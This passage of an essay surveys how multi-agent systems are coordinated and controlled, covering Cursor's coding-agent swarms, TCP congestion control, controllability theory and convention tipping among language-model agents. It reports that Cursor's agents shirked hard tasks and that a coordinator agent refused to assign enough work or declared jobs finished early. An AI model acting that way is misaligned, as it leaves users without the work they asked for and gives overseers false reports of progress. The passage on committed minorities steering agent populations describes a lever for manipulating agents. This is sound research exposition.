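In Dochkina's main comparison, the agents in the fixed order could choose their own roles, but they also saw one another's finished work, which the coordinator's agents did not. Much of the gain may therefore come from better information. The fixed order is also slow, because 256 agents need 256 turns. In a separate comparison, free rather than fixed roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5 per cent and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6 per cent. A language model graded all the answers, so these scores also depend on how that model grades.

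### Equals, planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tried similar structures with far more agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which all agents had equal status. Each agent chose its own tasks and recorded them in a shared file, which it had to lock before editing. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a simpler check, which reduced the waiting. But the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

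Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that came next. One began with a complete plan, which a lead agent then carried out with a group of workers. This design couldn't easily adjust when new problems appeared, and the slowest worker held up the others. Another put a single agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code and merging the results. That was too much for one agent, which sometimes refused to assign enough tasks or declared the job finished too early.

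In the design that Cursor kept, each planner handles part of the job and can delegate smaller parts to other planners. Workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code, without talking to one another, and report to the planner that requested the work. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which Cursor used this design to build a web browser from scratch. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor originally included a central agent that checked and merged everything, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The planners still set the tasks, but the workers had some discretion over how to do them.

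Planners working in parallel can also interfere with one another. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared an older and a newer version of the planner-and-worker system, which both had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused it less than two hours into the run. It had split the program into 54 packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. The new version used nine packages and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

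The new version requires planners to make sure that no two of them decide the same question. Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves conflicting edits. After four hours, the new version passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, depending on the models. It eventually passed all the tests with every combination of models. The old version's scores ranged from 11 to 77 per cent.

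Cursor changed many things between the two versions, including the software that stores and merges the code, so the comparison can't show which change helped most. It also doesn't show how a team of equals would have done on this task. Cursor tested its own product, although it graded the results with an existing test suite that the agents had not been told about.

### When local decisions nearly stopped the Internet

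The early Internet had no central controller setting how fast computers sent data. Each computer divided its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledged those that arrived. If an acknowledgement didn't come in time, the sender treated the packet as lost and sent it again.

This worked until the network became busy. Packets then waited in long queues, and senders sent new copies of packets that were merely late. The copies made the queues longer, which caused more senders to send copies. Nagle had described this "congestion collapse" in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984) and warned that a network could stay in that state. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40.

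Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, repaired the problem without adding a centre. His method limits how many unacknowledged packets a sender may have in the network:

1. The sender starts with one packet and raises the limit by one for each acknowledgement, so the limit doubles with each round trip.
2. If a packet goes missing, the sender takes this as a sign of congestion. It notes half the current limit and starts again from one packet.
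3. The limit doubles again until it reaches the noted level, and then rises by only about one packet per round trip.

Jacobson also improved the timers, so that senders were less likely to mistake a late packet for a lost one. In a test with four simultaneous transfers, repeats fell from about 4,000 of 11,000 packets under the old method to 89 of 8,281 under the new one.

Halving the limit and then raising it slowly also helps senders share a link more evenly, without any sender needing information about the others. Suppose a link overflows at 20 packets per round trip, and one sender has a limit of 16 while another has 4. If both lose a packet and halve their limits, they have 8 and 2. Each limit then rises by one packet per round trip, so after five round trips they have 13 and 7. The gap has fallen from 12 to 6, and the next halving reduces it to 3.

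Control was local before and after the repair, but Jacobson designed a rule for all senders that took away some of their discretion over how fast to send. He also recognised that senders can avoid overloading the network but can't guarantee fair shares, because only the routers where their traffic meets have enough information to do that.

### Vehicles that watch only their neighbours

A carefully designed local rule can still fail when the whole group has to stay in formation. Suppose couriers ride in a long column, and each tries to keep ten metres from the riders in front and behind. If every gap is independently off by about one metre, a column with 100 gaps is typically about 10 metres too long or too short. With 10,000 gaps, the error is typically about 100 metres, although every rider sees nearly correct spacing.

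*Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2012) calculates how such errors grow when random disturbances keep pushing the vehicles. The error is measured as the variance of each vehicle's displacement from its proper place, relative to the formation as a whole. The table shows how this variance grows with the number of vehicles, *N*, depending on what each vehicle can measure.

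| Formation | Only distances and speeds relative to its neighbours | Relative distances and its own speed | Its own position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | *N*³ | *N* | No growth |
| Flat grid | *N* | log *N* | No growth |
| Three-dimensional grid | *N*^(1/3) | No growth | No growth |

If vehicles in a line measure only their neighbours, a tenfold increase in the number of vehicles multiplies the variance of their displacement by a thousand, so the typical displacement grows by a factor of about 32. The factor is about 3.2 in a flat grid and about 1.5 in a three-dimensional grid.

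The errors come mainly from slow waves in which part of the line bunches up while another part stretches. In a long wave, a vehicle's neighbours are displaced almost as far as the vehicle itself, so it detects little error to correct. For the longest wave in a line, both the force that restores the vehicles' positions and the damping that slows them shrink in proportion to 1/*N*². The wave's variance is inversely proportional to the product of the two, so it grows as *N*⁴. Divided among *N* vehicles, this gives a variance per vehicle that grows as *N*³. Errors are smaller in a grid because it is shorter from end to end. For example, 10,000 vehicles make a line 10,000 long but a grid only 100 by 100.

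The analysis assumes identical vehicles in a regular pattern. Each uses a fixed number of neighbours and the same linear rule, stores no past measurements and can apply only limited force. Under these conditions, better measurements can remove the growth, but adjusting the rule can't. In a line, each vehicle needs measurements of its own position and speed. It also needs its target position at each moment, so somebody has to give all the vehicles a common timetable, which they can then follow without further commands.

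This doesn't contradict Zhou and Matias's finding that local controllers can come close to the best central one. The nodes in their networks measure their own states, whereas vehicles that watch only their neighbours measure the differences between their neighbours' states and their own.

### Where agents need discretion

A designer has to accept an agent's autonomy when somebody else owns the agent, because the designer has no authority over it. But this is no reason to give the designer's own agents the same freedom. For example, a courier firm doesn't have to let its own couriers choose their goals just because it can't control a rival's.

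Communication delay can also make discretion necessary, but usually only over means or plans. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a moving rover around a rock. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that the rover's own navigation system assessed 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. A fixed rule to stop at every rock would have been safe but very slow. People on Earth still chose the destinations, because a good destination stays good for much longer than a message takes to arrive.

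Most goals change slowly enough for a centre to send them in advance. An agent may lose contact for so long that its goal no longer makes sense, as when a fire crew arrives to find that its fire has burned out. The designer can prepare for this by also giving the agent a broader goal at the start, such as protecting the nearest village.

In other cases, an owner can choose whether to give its agents discretion. Discretion is most useful when an agent knows something the centre doesn't and its choices have little effect on other agents. For example, the courier who knows about the back stairs should be free to use them. Companies have so far given language-model agents fairly little discretion. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 per cent of agents in production use completed no more than ten steps before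 a person intervened.

Letting agents decide for themselves does harm when many agents' choices affect the same thing and none of them sees the combined effect. The senders of 1986 filled one another's queues, Cursor's agents edited the same files, and drivers who each take the fastest route can make everyone's journey longer. It is also risky when an agent can choose easy work over important work, as Cursor's agents did when they had equal status.

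A courier firm can therefore give its couriers different amounts of discretion for different decisions. It could assign the parcels centrally and let each courier choose her own streets, but impose a fixed rule at the bridge, where one courier's choice can block everyone else. If rival firms use the same bridge, the firm also needs them to agree to the rule.

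## Controllability in the exact sense

A courier firm can't command a rival's couriers, but it can influence them, because they react to its own couriers. Control theory offers an exact way to work out how much of a system someone can determine by acting directly on only a few of its parts. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. A dispatcher who can clear every traffic jam doesn't meet this demanding standard unless she can also put each courier on any street she likes.

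### One lever and three numbers

The standard model is

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*.

Here *x* is a list of *n* numbers describing the state of the system, and *x*′ lists their rates of change. The matrix *A* records how strongly the numbers affect one another's rates of change. The controller chooses the signals *u*, which can vary over time, and *B* records which numbers the signals act on directly.

Suppose an operator drives a delivery robot with a single lever. Three numbers describe the robot: the thrust of its motor (*x*₁), its speed (*x*₂) and its position (*x*₃). The lever changes the thrust, the thrust changes the speed, and the speed changes the position. In suitable units, and ignoring friction,

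*x*₁′ = *u*, *x*₂′ = *x*₁, *x*₃′ = *x*₂.

The numbers form a chain, 1 → 2 → 3, and the input acts directly only on number 1.

Kalman's 1963 test for controllability uses the columns of *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on, up to *A*^(*n*−1)*B*. The system is controllable exactly when these columns have rank *n*, meaning that *n* of them are linearly independent. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) explains that the test works because every state the controller can reach from zero is a combination of these columns. *B* shows what the input changes directly, *AB* what it changes through one link, and *A*²*B* what it changes through two.

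For the chain, the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rank is 3, so the operator can bring the robot to any combination of position, speed and thrust using only the lever.

Now suppose the lever works two robots at once. The thrust they share is *x*₁, their speeds are *x*₂ and *x*₃, and friction slows them at rates *r*₂ and *r*₃:

*x*₁′ = *u*, *x*₂′ = *x*₁ − *r*₂*x*₂, *x*₃′ = *x*₁ − *r*₃*x*₃.

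| System | *B* | *AB* | *A*²*B* | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot (the chain) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Two robots without friction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Two robots, both with friction 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) | 2 |
| Two robots, with friction 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −2) | 3 |

If the robots are identical, every push changes both speeds equally. The operator can choose their average speed but cannot affect the difference between their speeds, so the system is uncontrollable.

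Different friction rates restore controllability. The operator can push both robots forward, let them coast, and then push them briefly backwards. By then the robot with more friction has lost more speed, so the same backward push can stop it while the other is still rolling forward. The determinant of the three columns is *r*₂ − *r*₃, so the test fails only if the two rates are exactly equal.

An uncontrollable system may still behave acceptably. If the robots have equal friction, any difference between their speeds fades without the operator's help, but if they have no friction, the difference never fades.

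### How many inputs a network needs

Kalman's test requires the numbers in *A*, but engineers often know only which parts affect which. Lin (1974), in *Structural Controllability*, showed what they can conclude from the pattern of links alone. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of link strengths makes it controllable. Nearly every choice then does, and the exceptions require exact coincidences among the strengths, which a tiny change in those strengths can remove.

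Lin proved that a network can fail to be structurally controllable in only two ways. Either the inputs have no path to some node, or some group of nodes is influenced by fewer sources than it has members. The two frictionless robots fail in the second way, because both speeds depend only on the thrust. With friction, each speed also depends on itself, so the two speeds have three sources between them.

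Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks*, turned this into a method for counting the inputs a network needs. They select the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. A node is "matched" if a selected link ends there. Each unmatched node, called a driver node, needs its own input. If every node is matched, one input is enough.

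In the chain, both links can be selected and only node 1 remains unmatched, so one input is enough. With two frictionless robots, both links start at the thrust, so only one can be selected and the system needs two inputs. If a hundred frictionless robots share the thrust, only one of the 101 numbers is matched, so the system needs a hundred inputs. A computer can find the largest matching quickly even in a very large network.

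The share of nodes that needed separate inputs varied widely across real networks. It was about 80 per cent in networks of genes that switch one another on and off, and about a third in the Texas power grid. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* needed 49 inputs for 297 neurons, and a network of 77 employees at a manufacturing company needed only one.

The number of inputs needed depended mainly on how many links each node had. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) notes that sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links need the most inputs, and that many networks of this kind evolved to control some other process. Driver nodes tended not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links. A hub passes the same influence to many neighbours, as the shared thrust does, so a controller can't set those neighbours separately by driving the hub.

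These counts depend heavily on the model. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) places the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes, and gene networks then become particularly easy to control.

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) object to a more basic assumption of the 2011 method. When the network data include no link from a node to itself, the method assumes that the node's value changes only if something else acts on it. Real nodes usually have dynamics of their own. Proteins break down, animals die, and a neuron's activity returns to its resting level.

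If every node has an internal rate, each has a link to itself. Those links alone match every node, so one input signal is enough for any network. For example, the two robots need two inputs without friction, but only one if their friction rates differ. The signal may have to enter at several places, since every node must receive it either directly or through other nodes. One broadcast signal is enough even if there are no links between the nodes, provided their internal rates all differ.

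Cowan and colleagues accept the earlier paper's mathematics and don't recommend running a power grid with one signal. They call their own conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and take it as a reason to doubt this use of structural controllability. They also concede that ignoring internal rates may be reasonable when a controller acts much faster than the nodes change on their own.

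The exceptions that both papers set aside are also more common in engineering than in nature. Two species in a food web are unlikely to have exactly equal rates, but a firm that buys a thousand identical robots gets equal rates by design. Wear and manufacturing faults would make the robots slightly different, and the fleet would then pass Kalman's test. This would help the operator little, because the test doesn't measure how large her control inputs would have to be.

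### The effort it would take

Engineers often measure control effort by squaring the signal and adding up the squares over time. They call the total control energy, although it needn't correspond to fuel or electricity. With two robots on one lever, the energy needed to create a given difference in speed within a given time is roughly proportional to 1/(*r*₂ − *r*₃)² when the rates are close. If the rates differ by 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the operator has to push about ten times as hard and uses about a hundred times the energy.

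More robots make the problem far worse. Suppose the robots have friction rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the signal now sets their thrust directly. The operator wants one robot to move at speed 1 at a chosen moment while all the others stand still. The table gives the least energy needed for the hardest choice of robot, with unlimited time to prepare.

| Robots | One shared signal | A separate signal for each robot |
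|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 900 | 6 |
| 5 | about 790,000 | 10 |
| 10 | about 19 trillion | 20 |

All of these systems pass Kalman's test. But when one signal controls ten robots, the robots respond so similarly that the operator needs huge pushes that almost cancel out. No real motor could produce these pushes, and a tiny error in any friction rate would ruin the result.

Cowan and colleagues therefore recommend looking for "almost uncontrollable" states, which the controller could reach only with excessively large inputs. Engineers generally treat such states as uncontrollable.

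Other researchers found the same pattern in networks whose nodes affect one another. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2014) proves that in stable networks with symmetric links, the energy needed grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of driven nodes stays constant. If the controller drives a fixed fraction of the nodes, some networks need no more energy as they grow. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) reports that with one driven node, the energy for the hardest changes grows exponentially with network size. When the controller drives every node, that energy grows more slowly than the network.

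A controller may also be able to bring a system to a state without being able to keep it there. At constant thrust, robots with friction 1 and 2 settle at speeds in the ratio 2 to 1. The operator can make their speeds equal for a moment, but the speeds soon diverge again. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding several quantities at independently chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities. Even if one input can bring the system to every state, it can hold only one quantity at a chosen value.

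Choosing where to apply the inputs is hard too. In *Minimal Controllability Problems*, Olshevsky (2014) proved that finding the smallest set of nodes to act on is NP-hard when the strengths of the links are given. It is also NP-hard to guarantee a set within a certain factor of the smallest, where the factor grows with the logarithm of the network's size. These results are compatible with the fast matching method, which counts independent signals regardless of how many nodes each one touches and ignores coincidences among the link strengths. The difficulty is milder in practice. In Olshevsky's tests on random networks, a simple procedure that repeatedly adds the node that raises the rank most came close to the best answer.

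These results show that a large system is hard to control through a few of its members, but size alone doesn't prevent control by a controller with a link to every member. Google's Borg can send a separate command to each machine in its cell, much like the operator with a separate signal for each robot. By contrast, a firm that owns 20 of a town's 2,000 couriers would have to rely on the reactions of the other 1,980 to control where each of them went.

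### Where couriers differ from robots on a lever

Liu and Barabási say that control in this exact sense requires a map of which parts affect which others, a description of how each part behaves, and the ability to influence some of the parts. They say most complex systems fail to meet at least one of these requirements. For example, when their review appeared, researchers had mapped less than 20 per cent of the potential interactions between proteins in human cells.

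Agents can join or leave an open system. When they do, *x*, *A* and *B* all change size, and the controller's target state may include a courier who has left.

The controller also has to know how the agents behave, and it can learn some of this while it acts. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner with a limited budget who wants to move people's opinions towards a target but doesn't know how easily each person is influenced. The algorithm alternates between estimating this susceptibility and using the latest estimate to choose the next intervention. The paper gives conditions under which the opinions converge to the target. However, the planner already knows the general form of people's behaviour and has to estimate only their susceptibility.

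Agents that respond strategically are a more serious problem because, unlike a robot's friction, their behaviour can depend on why the controller acts. Suppose a firm slows its own couriers on one street so that a rival's couriers will choose another. The rival may notice, tell its couriers to stay where they are, and wait for the firm to give up. In the model, *A* then changes because of the controller's choice of *u*, so a signal calculated from the old *A* may have the wrong effect. Better measurements of the rival's past behaviour won't solve this if the rival deliberately changes its behaviour.

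### Moving everyone to the same outcome

Controllers rarely need to choose every agent's state separately. Often they only want all the agents to do the same thing, and a few of them may be able to bring this about.

The stubborn courier who brought all her colleagues to 50 minutes could have brought them to 30 instead, but she couldn't have kept one at 20 and another at 40, because averaging would have pulled both towards her own number. Like the operator with two identical robots, she has no lasting control over the differences between her colleagues' numbers. *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a model where opinions split into opposing clusters, holding one agent's opinion fixed is likewise enough to bring all the others to it.

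Language-model agents don't follow an averaging formula, but they too can change a convention together. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game. In each interaction:

1. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
2. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.
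3. Each agent remembers only its most recent interactions, usually the last five. Its instructions don't mention a wider population.

With 24 agents and ten possible names, the whole population soon agreed on one name, although nobody had told the agents to reach a general agreement. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a single name.

The researchers then started populations in complete agreement on one of two names and added committed agents, which always used the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to change the whole population's choice. The "stronger" name is the one that populations usually settled on when they started without any memories.

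| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The figures for language models range from zero to two thirds. With Llama 3.1, agreement on the weaker name collapsed without any committed agents. There is therefore no general rule about how large a minority has to be. The figures also depend on the time allowed. For three of the models, a minority counted as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 rounds, each with as many interactions as there were agents. A smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Most of the figures come from ten runs, but those for Llama 3 come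 from three runs.

Llama 3.1 agents without memories chose the names Q and M almost equally often, so testing single agents in that state wouldn't have revealed which name was stronger. The difference appeared only once they had some history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this, repeated across the population, favoured M. A controller who needed to know the agents' dynamics would therefore have to study them with many different memories.

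Larger populations can be easier to predict. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that group size can have irregular, model-dependent effects on which convention wins, but that above a critical size, simulations match the predictions of a mean-field calculation. A predictable outcome can still be undesirable. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested populations of 20 to 500 agents and found that the pull of the majority stayed about the same or became slightly stronger as the group grew. It concludes that larger groups may be slightly more prone to settle on a bad opinion.

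### What a committed minority can't do

Twenty-four agents choosing between two names have 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations of choices. The committed agents in these experiments aimed for only the two in which everyone agrees, so flipping a convention is much less than controlling the population.

Even moving a population from one unanimous outcome to another isn't always possible. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated how large a committed group must be to switch a large population between conventions, using eight conventions and four language models. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 per cent could switch the population from one convention to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the population changed in one direction spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could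 change it back. In some Llama populations, a tiny minority could destroy the existing agreement, but no committed group could establish a stable new one.

Controllability requires a route from every state to every other. Direct changes don't provide all of these routes, even among the eight unanimous states, although Flint and colleagues found that some changes impossible to make directly could be made in stages. A convention that resists a direct change to one alternative may therefore still be changed by a group willing to take several steps.

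These populations were also fully mixed, so any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead gave each agent a fixed set of neighbours. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models, and studied committed minorities in populations of 10,000. In the network where the number of links per agent varied most, the median minority needed was 3 per cent if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they occupied the nodes with the fewest links.

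The driver nodes in the work of Liu, Slotine and Barabási tended not to be hubs, whereas hubs are the best places for a committed minority. The models are very different, but there is reason to expect this contrast, because a hub spreads the same influence to many neighbours. That helps to get them all to make the same choice but not to set each one separately.

The effect of the network depended on the model. When committed agents had random positions, overturning GPT-4o's stronger word took a median committed share of 16.6 per cent in a mixed population and 12.2 per cent when every agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 23.7 per cent in a mixed population to 30.7 per cent with fixed neighbours. With one pair of words, mixed populations of Llama agents never agreed, but populations with four fixed neighbours always did. When Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling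 the neighbours, the agreement disappeared again.

The naming game is much simpler than the work companies give to agents. All its names are equally good, agents have very short memories, and every population consists of copies of one model. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulation with language models as still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently and have biases. These problems are a strong reason not to treat the agents as stand-ins for people, but they matter less when the question is how language-model agents themselves behave. Even then, other models or instructions could produce very different thresholds.

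The experiments also leave out openness, because Flint and colleagues fixed the size and membership of the committed group throughout each trial. In an open system, a designer could add committed agents to replace a harmful convention, but so could anyone else whose agents the system admits. The 3 per cent figure for the hubs of the most uneven network amounts to only 300 agents in a population of 10,000.

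## Steering agents by rules and incentives

Committed agents influence a population through their own choices. Whoever runs the place where agents meet can also influence them from outside. For example, the owner of the town's narrow bridge can't command any firm's couriers, but she has a lot of control over what happens on the bridge.

### What a designer can still fix

The bridge owner can influence the couriers in four ways:

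- She can change which actions are possible, for example with a gate that admits one courier at a time.
- She can set norms, which are rules that couriers are able to break, and sanction those who break them. She might fine couriers who don't give way to anyone carrying medicine.
- She can change the payoffs, with a toll that makes crossing at nine o'clock dearer than crossing at ten.
- She can change what the couriers know, with a display that shows the length of the queue.

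Researchers call it regimentation when a barrier, such as a gate, makes a violation impossible. Regimentation works even on a courier who has never heard of the rule or has no money to pay a fine. But someone has to anticipate the violation and find a barrier that blocks it without blocking much else, and a gate, for example, can't detect whether a parcel contains medicine.

Fines can deter acts that no barrier could block, but only if somebody notices the violation, knows who committed it and can take something from the offender. Suppose pushing into the queue saves a courier time worth €2, and a camera catches one in ten offenders. A courier who compares her average gain with her average loss will push in unless the fine exceeds €20. If she has only €15 to lose, no fine will deter her at that detection rate, and the owner has to catch more than about 13 per cent of offenders.

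The fine also has to matter to whoever controls the courier. A program with no budget of its own may not respond to a fine, but a fine gives the owner who pays it a reason to change the program.

### Pigou's two roads

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing actions that harm other people, and he used a choice between two roads as an example. In the standard modern version, one road always takes 1 hour. The other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if all of them do.

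The second road never takes longer than the first, so selfish drivers all choose it and their journeys take 1 hour. If only a share *x* used it, the average journey would take

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*² hours.

The average travel time is lowest when *x* is 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour on the first road and the other half take half an hour on the second, which averages 3/4 of an hour. But the split doesn't last, because a driver on the first road can save half an hour by switching and doesn't consider the delay she causes others.

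When one more driver joins the second road, she slows everyone on it slightly, and these small delays add up to *x* hours, or half an hour at the best split. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time charges her for this delay. Her travel time and toll on the second road are then together worth *x* + 1/2 hours to her. When *x* is 1/2, this equals the one hour that the first road takes, so the drivers divide equally between the roads without anyone telling them which to take.

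Drivers gain only if they get the toll revenue back. A driver on the second road spends half an hour travelling and pays a toll worth another half-hour, so her total cost is still 1 hour. The entire gain is the revenue, which is worth an average of a quarter of an hour per driver over all drivers.

Whoever sets the toll must know how traffic slows the road and how much drivers would pay to save time. If drivers value the toll at only a quarter of an hour, three quarters of them use the second road and the average journey takes about 49 minutes, which still achieves most of the possible saving. If they value it at a full hour, nobody uses the second road and the average returns to 60 minutes. The toll-setter can correct such mistakes by watching the traffic and adjusting the price, without knowing anything about individual drivers. But she has to identify and charge every car that uses the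 road, and the toll loses its effect if drivers find a free side street around it.

Limited information could produce the same split without a toll. If half the drivers did not know about the second road, they would stay on the first, and the average journey would take 3/4 of an hour. A display showing both travel times would then make the average journey longer.

*How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proved that when delays rise linearly with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route take at most a third longer on average than they would under the best possible routing. Pigou's example reaches that limit, so a toll can't save a larger share of travel time on any other network of this kind.

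Tolls also work in practice. Stockholm tested a charge for driving into or out of the inner city during the first seven months of 2006, using cameras that read number plates. *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) reports that traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent. The city could enforce the charge because cars have number plates and registered owners, which many software agents lack.

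### Rules in three systems

The designers of a social law assume that everyone will obey it. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that such a law can be hard to find, but they also give a simple one for robots on a grid. Every robot must keep moving around a single loop that passes through every square, all in the same direction. The robots can't collide, because each moves into a square that is empty or that another robot is leaving. Each can still plan its own errands, since it can reach every square.

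The disadvantage is that robots may have to take long detours. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to make 99 moves, although no two squares are more than 18 moves apart by the shortest route. The law also makes no provision for disobedience, so if one robot stops, the one behind runs into it.

An electronic institution lets in agents that its designer didn't build, but controls what they can say to one another. Noriega's thesis *Agent-Mediated Auctions* (1997) took as its model the fish market in the Spanish port of Blanes, where the auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer accepts one. In the Fishmarket system that Noriega and colleagues built, a software agent registers, enters the auction and settles its account in separate "scenes". The institution places its own program between each outside agent and the market, and this program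 passes on only the messages that the agent's role allows at that moment. A buyer therefore can't bid before registering, or bid for a box of fish that another buyer has already bought.

Fishmarket also uses sanctions. If a buyer makes a bid that its credit doesn't cover, the institution fines it and runs the round again at a higher price. If the buyer can't pay the fine, the institution expels it. The designers could have blocked these bids as well, since the institution keeps the buyers' accounts. But the institution can't control what buyers tell one another outside the market. Fishmarket served mainly as a research testbed in which trading agents competed.

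Commitment-based protocols leave even more to the agents. *Agents for Process Coherence in Virtual Enterprises* (Jain, Aparicio and Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relationship between a debtor, a creditor, a condition the debtor must make true, and a context that acts as witness and settles disputes. The debtor can fulfil the commitment, delegate it or cancel it, and the creditor can release the debtor or transfer the claim to someone else. Further commitments restrict these moves, since a promise the debtor could cancel freely would be worthless.

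In one example, an assembly plant orders 20 valves from one supplier and 40 hoses from another for the same day. The hoses arrive but the valves don't, so the plant's agent sends a reminder. When the valves arrive, the agent pays for them, minus a late fee. If the supplier had stopped making that valve, it could have committed to delivering a better model at the same price. The agents don't need access to one another's programs, because all that matters is whether the valves have arrived.

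The plant can easily enforce the late fee because it hasn't paid yet. If it had paid in advance, it would have to get the fee back from the supplier, perhaps with the help of the context. Jain and colleagues built a prototype of the system, but their article doesn't report any use of it in a real supply chain.

### Computation as a market

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed organising the inside of computer systems as markets. Pieces of software would charge one another for their services and pay for the machines they used, and prices would combine many local decisions into an efficient use of the whole system. A program that needed data sorted, for example, could buy that service from whichever sorting program offered the best price. The final user would pay all the direct and indirect costs of a request. If the user also owned the machines and the software,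 the money would circulate, and its only use would be the information in the prices.

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes a system in which an auction allocates processor time and negotiation allocates storage. The storage market also clears out data that nobody needs. Each object pays rent for its space and charges the objects that use it. Two abandoned objects that refer only to each other can pass the same money back and forth, but they receive none from outside, so they eventually run out of rent money and lose their space. This works even if the two objects are on computers whose owners don't trust each other.

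The market still needs hard technical limits. *Markets and Computation* lists support for encapsulation as one of its foundations. Encapsulation prevents one program from tampering with another's contents. Without it, a program could take what it needed instead of buying it.

Ethereum, a network of independently owned computers that run shared programs, sells computation to strangers and charges for every step. Since 2021, its base price has risen automatically when demand exceeds a target and fallen when demand is below it. If a program uses up the fee its user has offered, it stops, whoever the user is.

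### Social control and hard limits

Castelfranchi regards total technical control as an illusion. In *Engineering Social Order*, he expects the control that agents exercise over one another to be one of the most effective ways of keeping order, particularly when it is decentralised and autonomous. For example, a courier who sees that a colleague has left parcels out in the rain can complain, refuse to trade jobs with her and warn others. Such control uses the local knowledge that Hayek emphasised, and it can deal with misconduct that nobody thought to forbid.

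But social control puts a burden on those who exercise it. The colleague who refuses to trade jobs with the offender may lose a convenient trade herself, while every courier benefits if the offender improves. Each courier would therefore prefer that someone else punish the offender. Couriers can also spread false accusations about a rival or jointly enforce a bad norm.

Castelfranchi is right that technical control can't be total, but it can be complete within a limited area. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses two simulated games to compare a hard limit with a system that detects violations and intervenes. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource and break a norm by taking too large a share. In the other, they contribute to a common fund and break a norm by contributing too little. All the learning agents already lose some reward for each violation.

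The intervention system works in four stages:

1. It keeps a record of the agents' actions.
2. It raises an alarm when the pattern of behaviour changes.
3. It estimates which agents are most responsible.
4. It reduces those agents' rewards further and changes their policies.

Alqithami ran nine methods 30 times each in 324 combinations of conditions, for a total of 87,480 runs. The conditions included 10, 50 or 100 agents, three sizes of penalty, and up to 10 per cent of the agents turning hostile after 200 steps. The intervention system had fewer violations than ordinary learning in 96 per cent of the combinations, but the median reduction was only 11.9 per cent, and total reward hardly changed.

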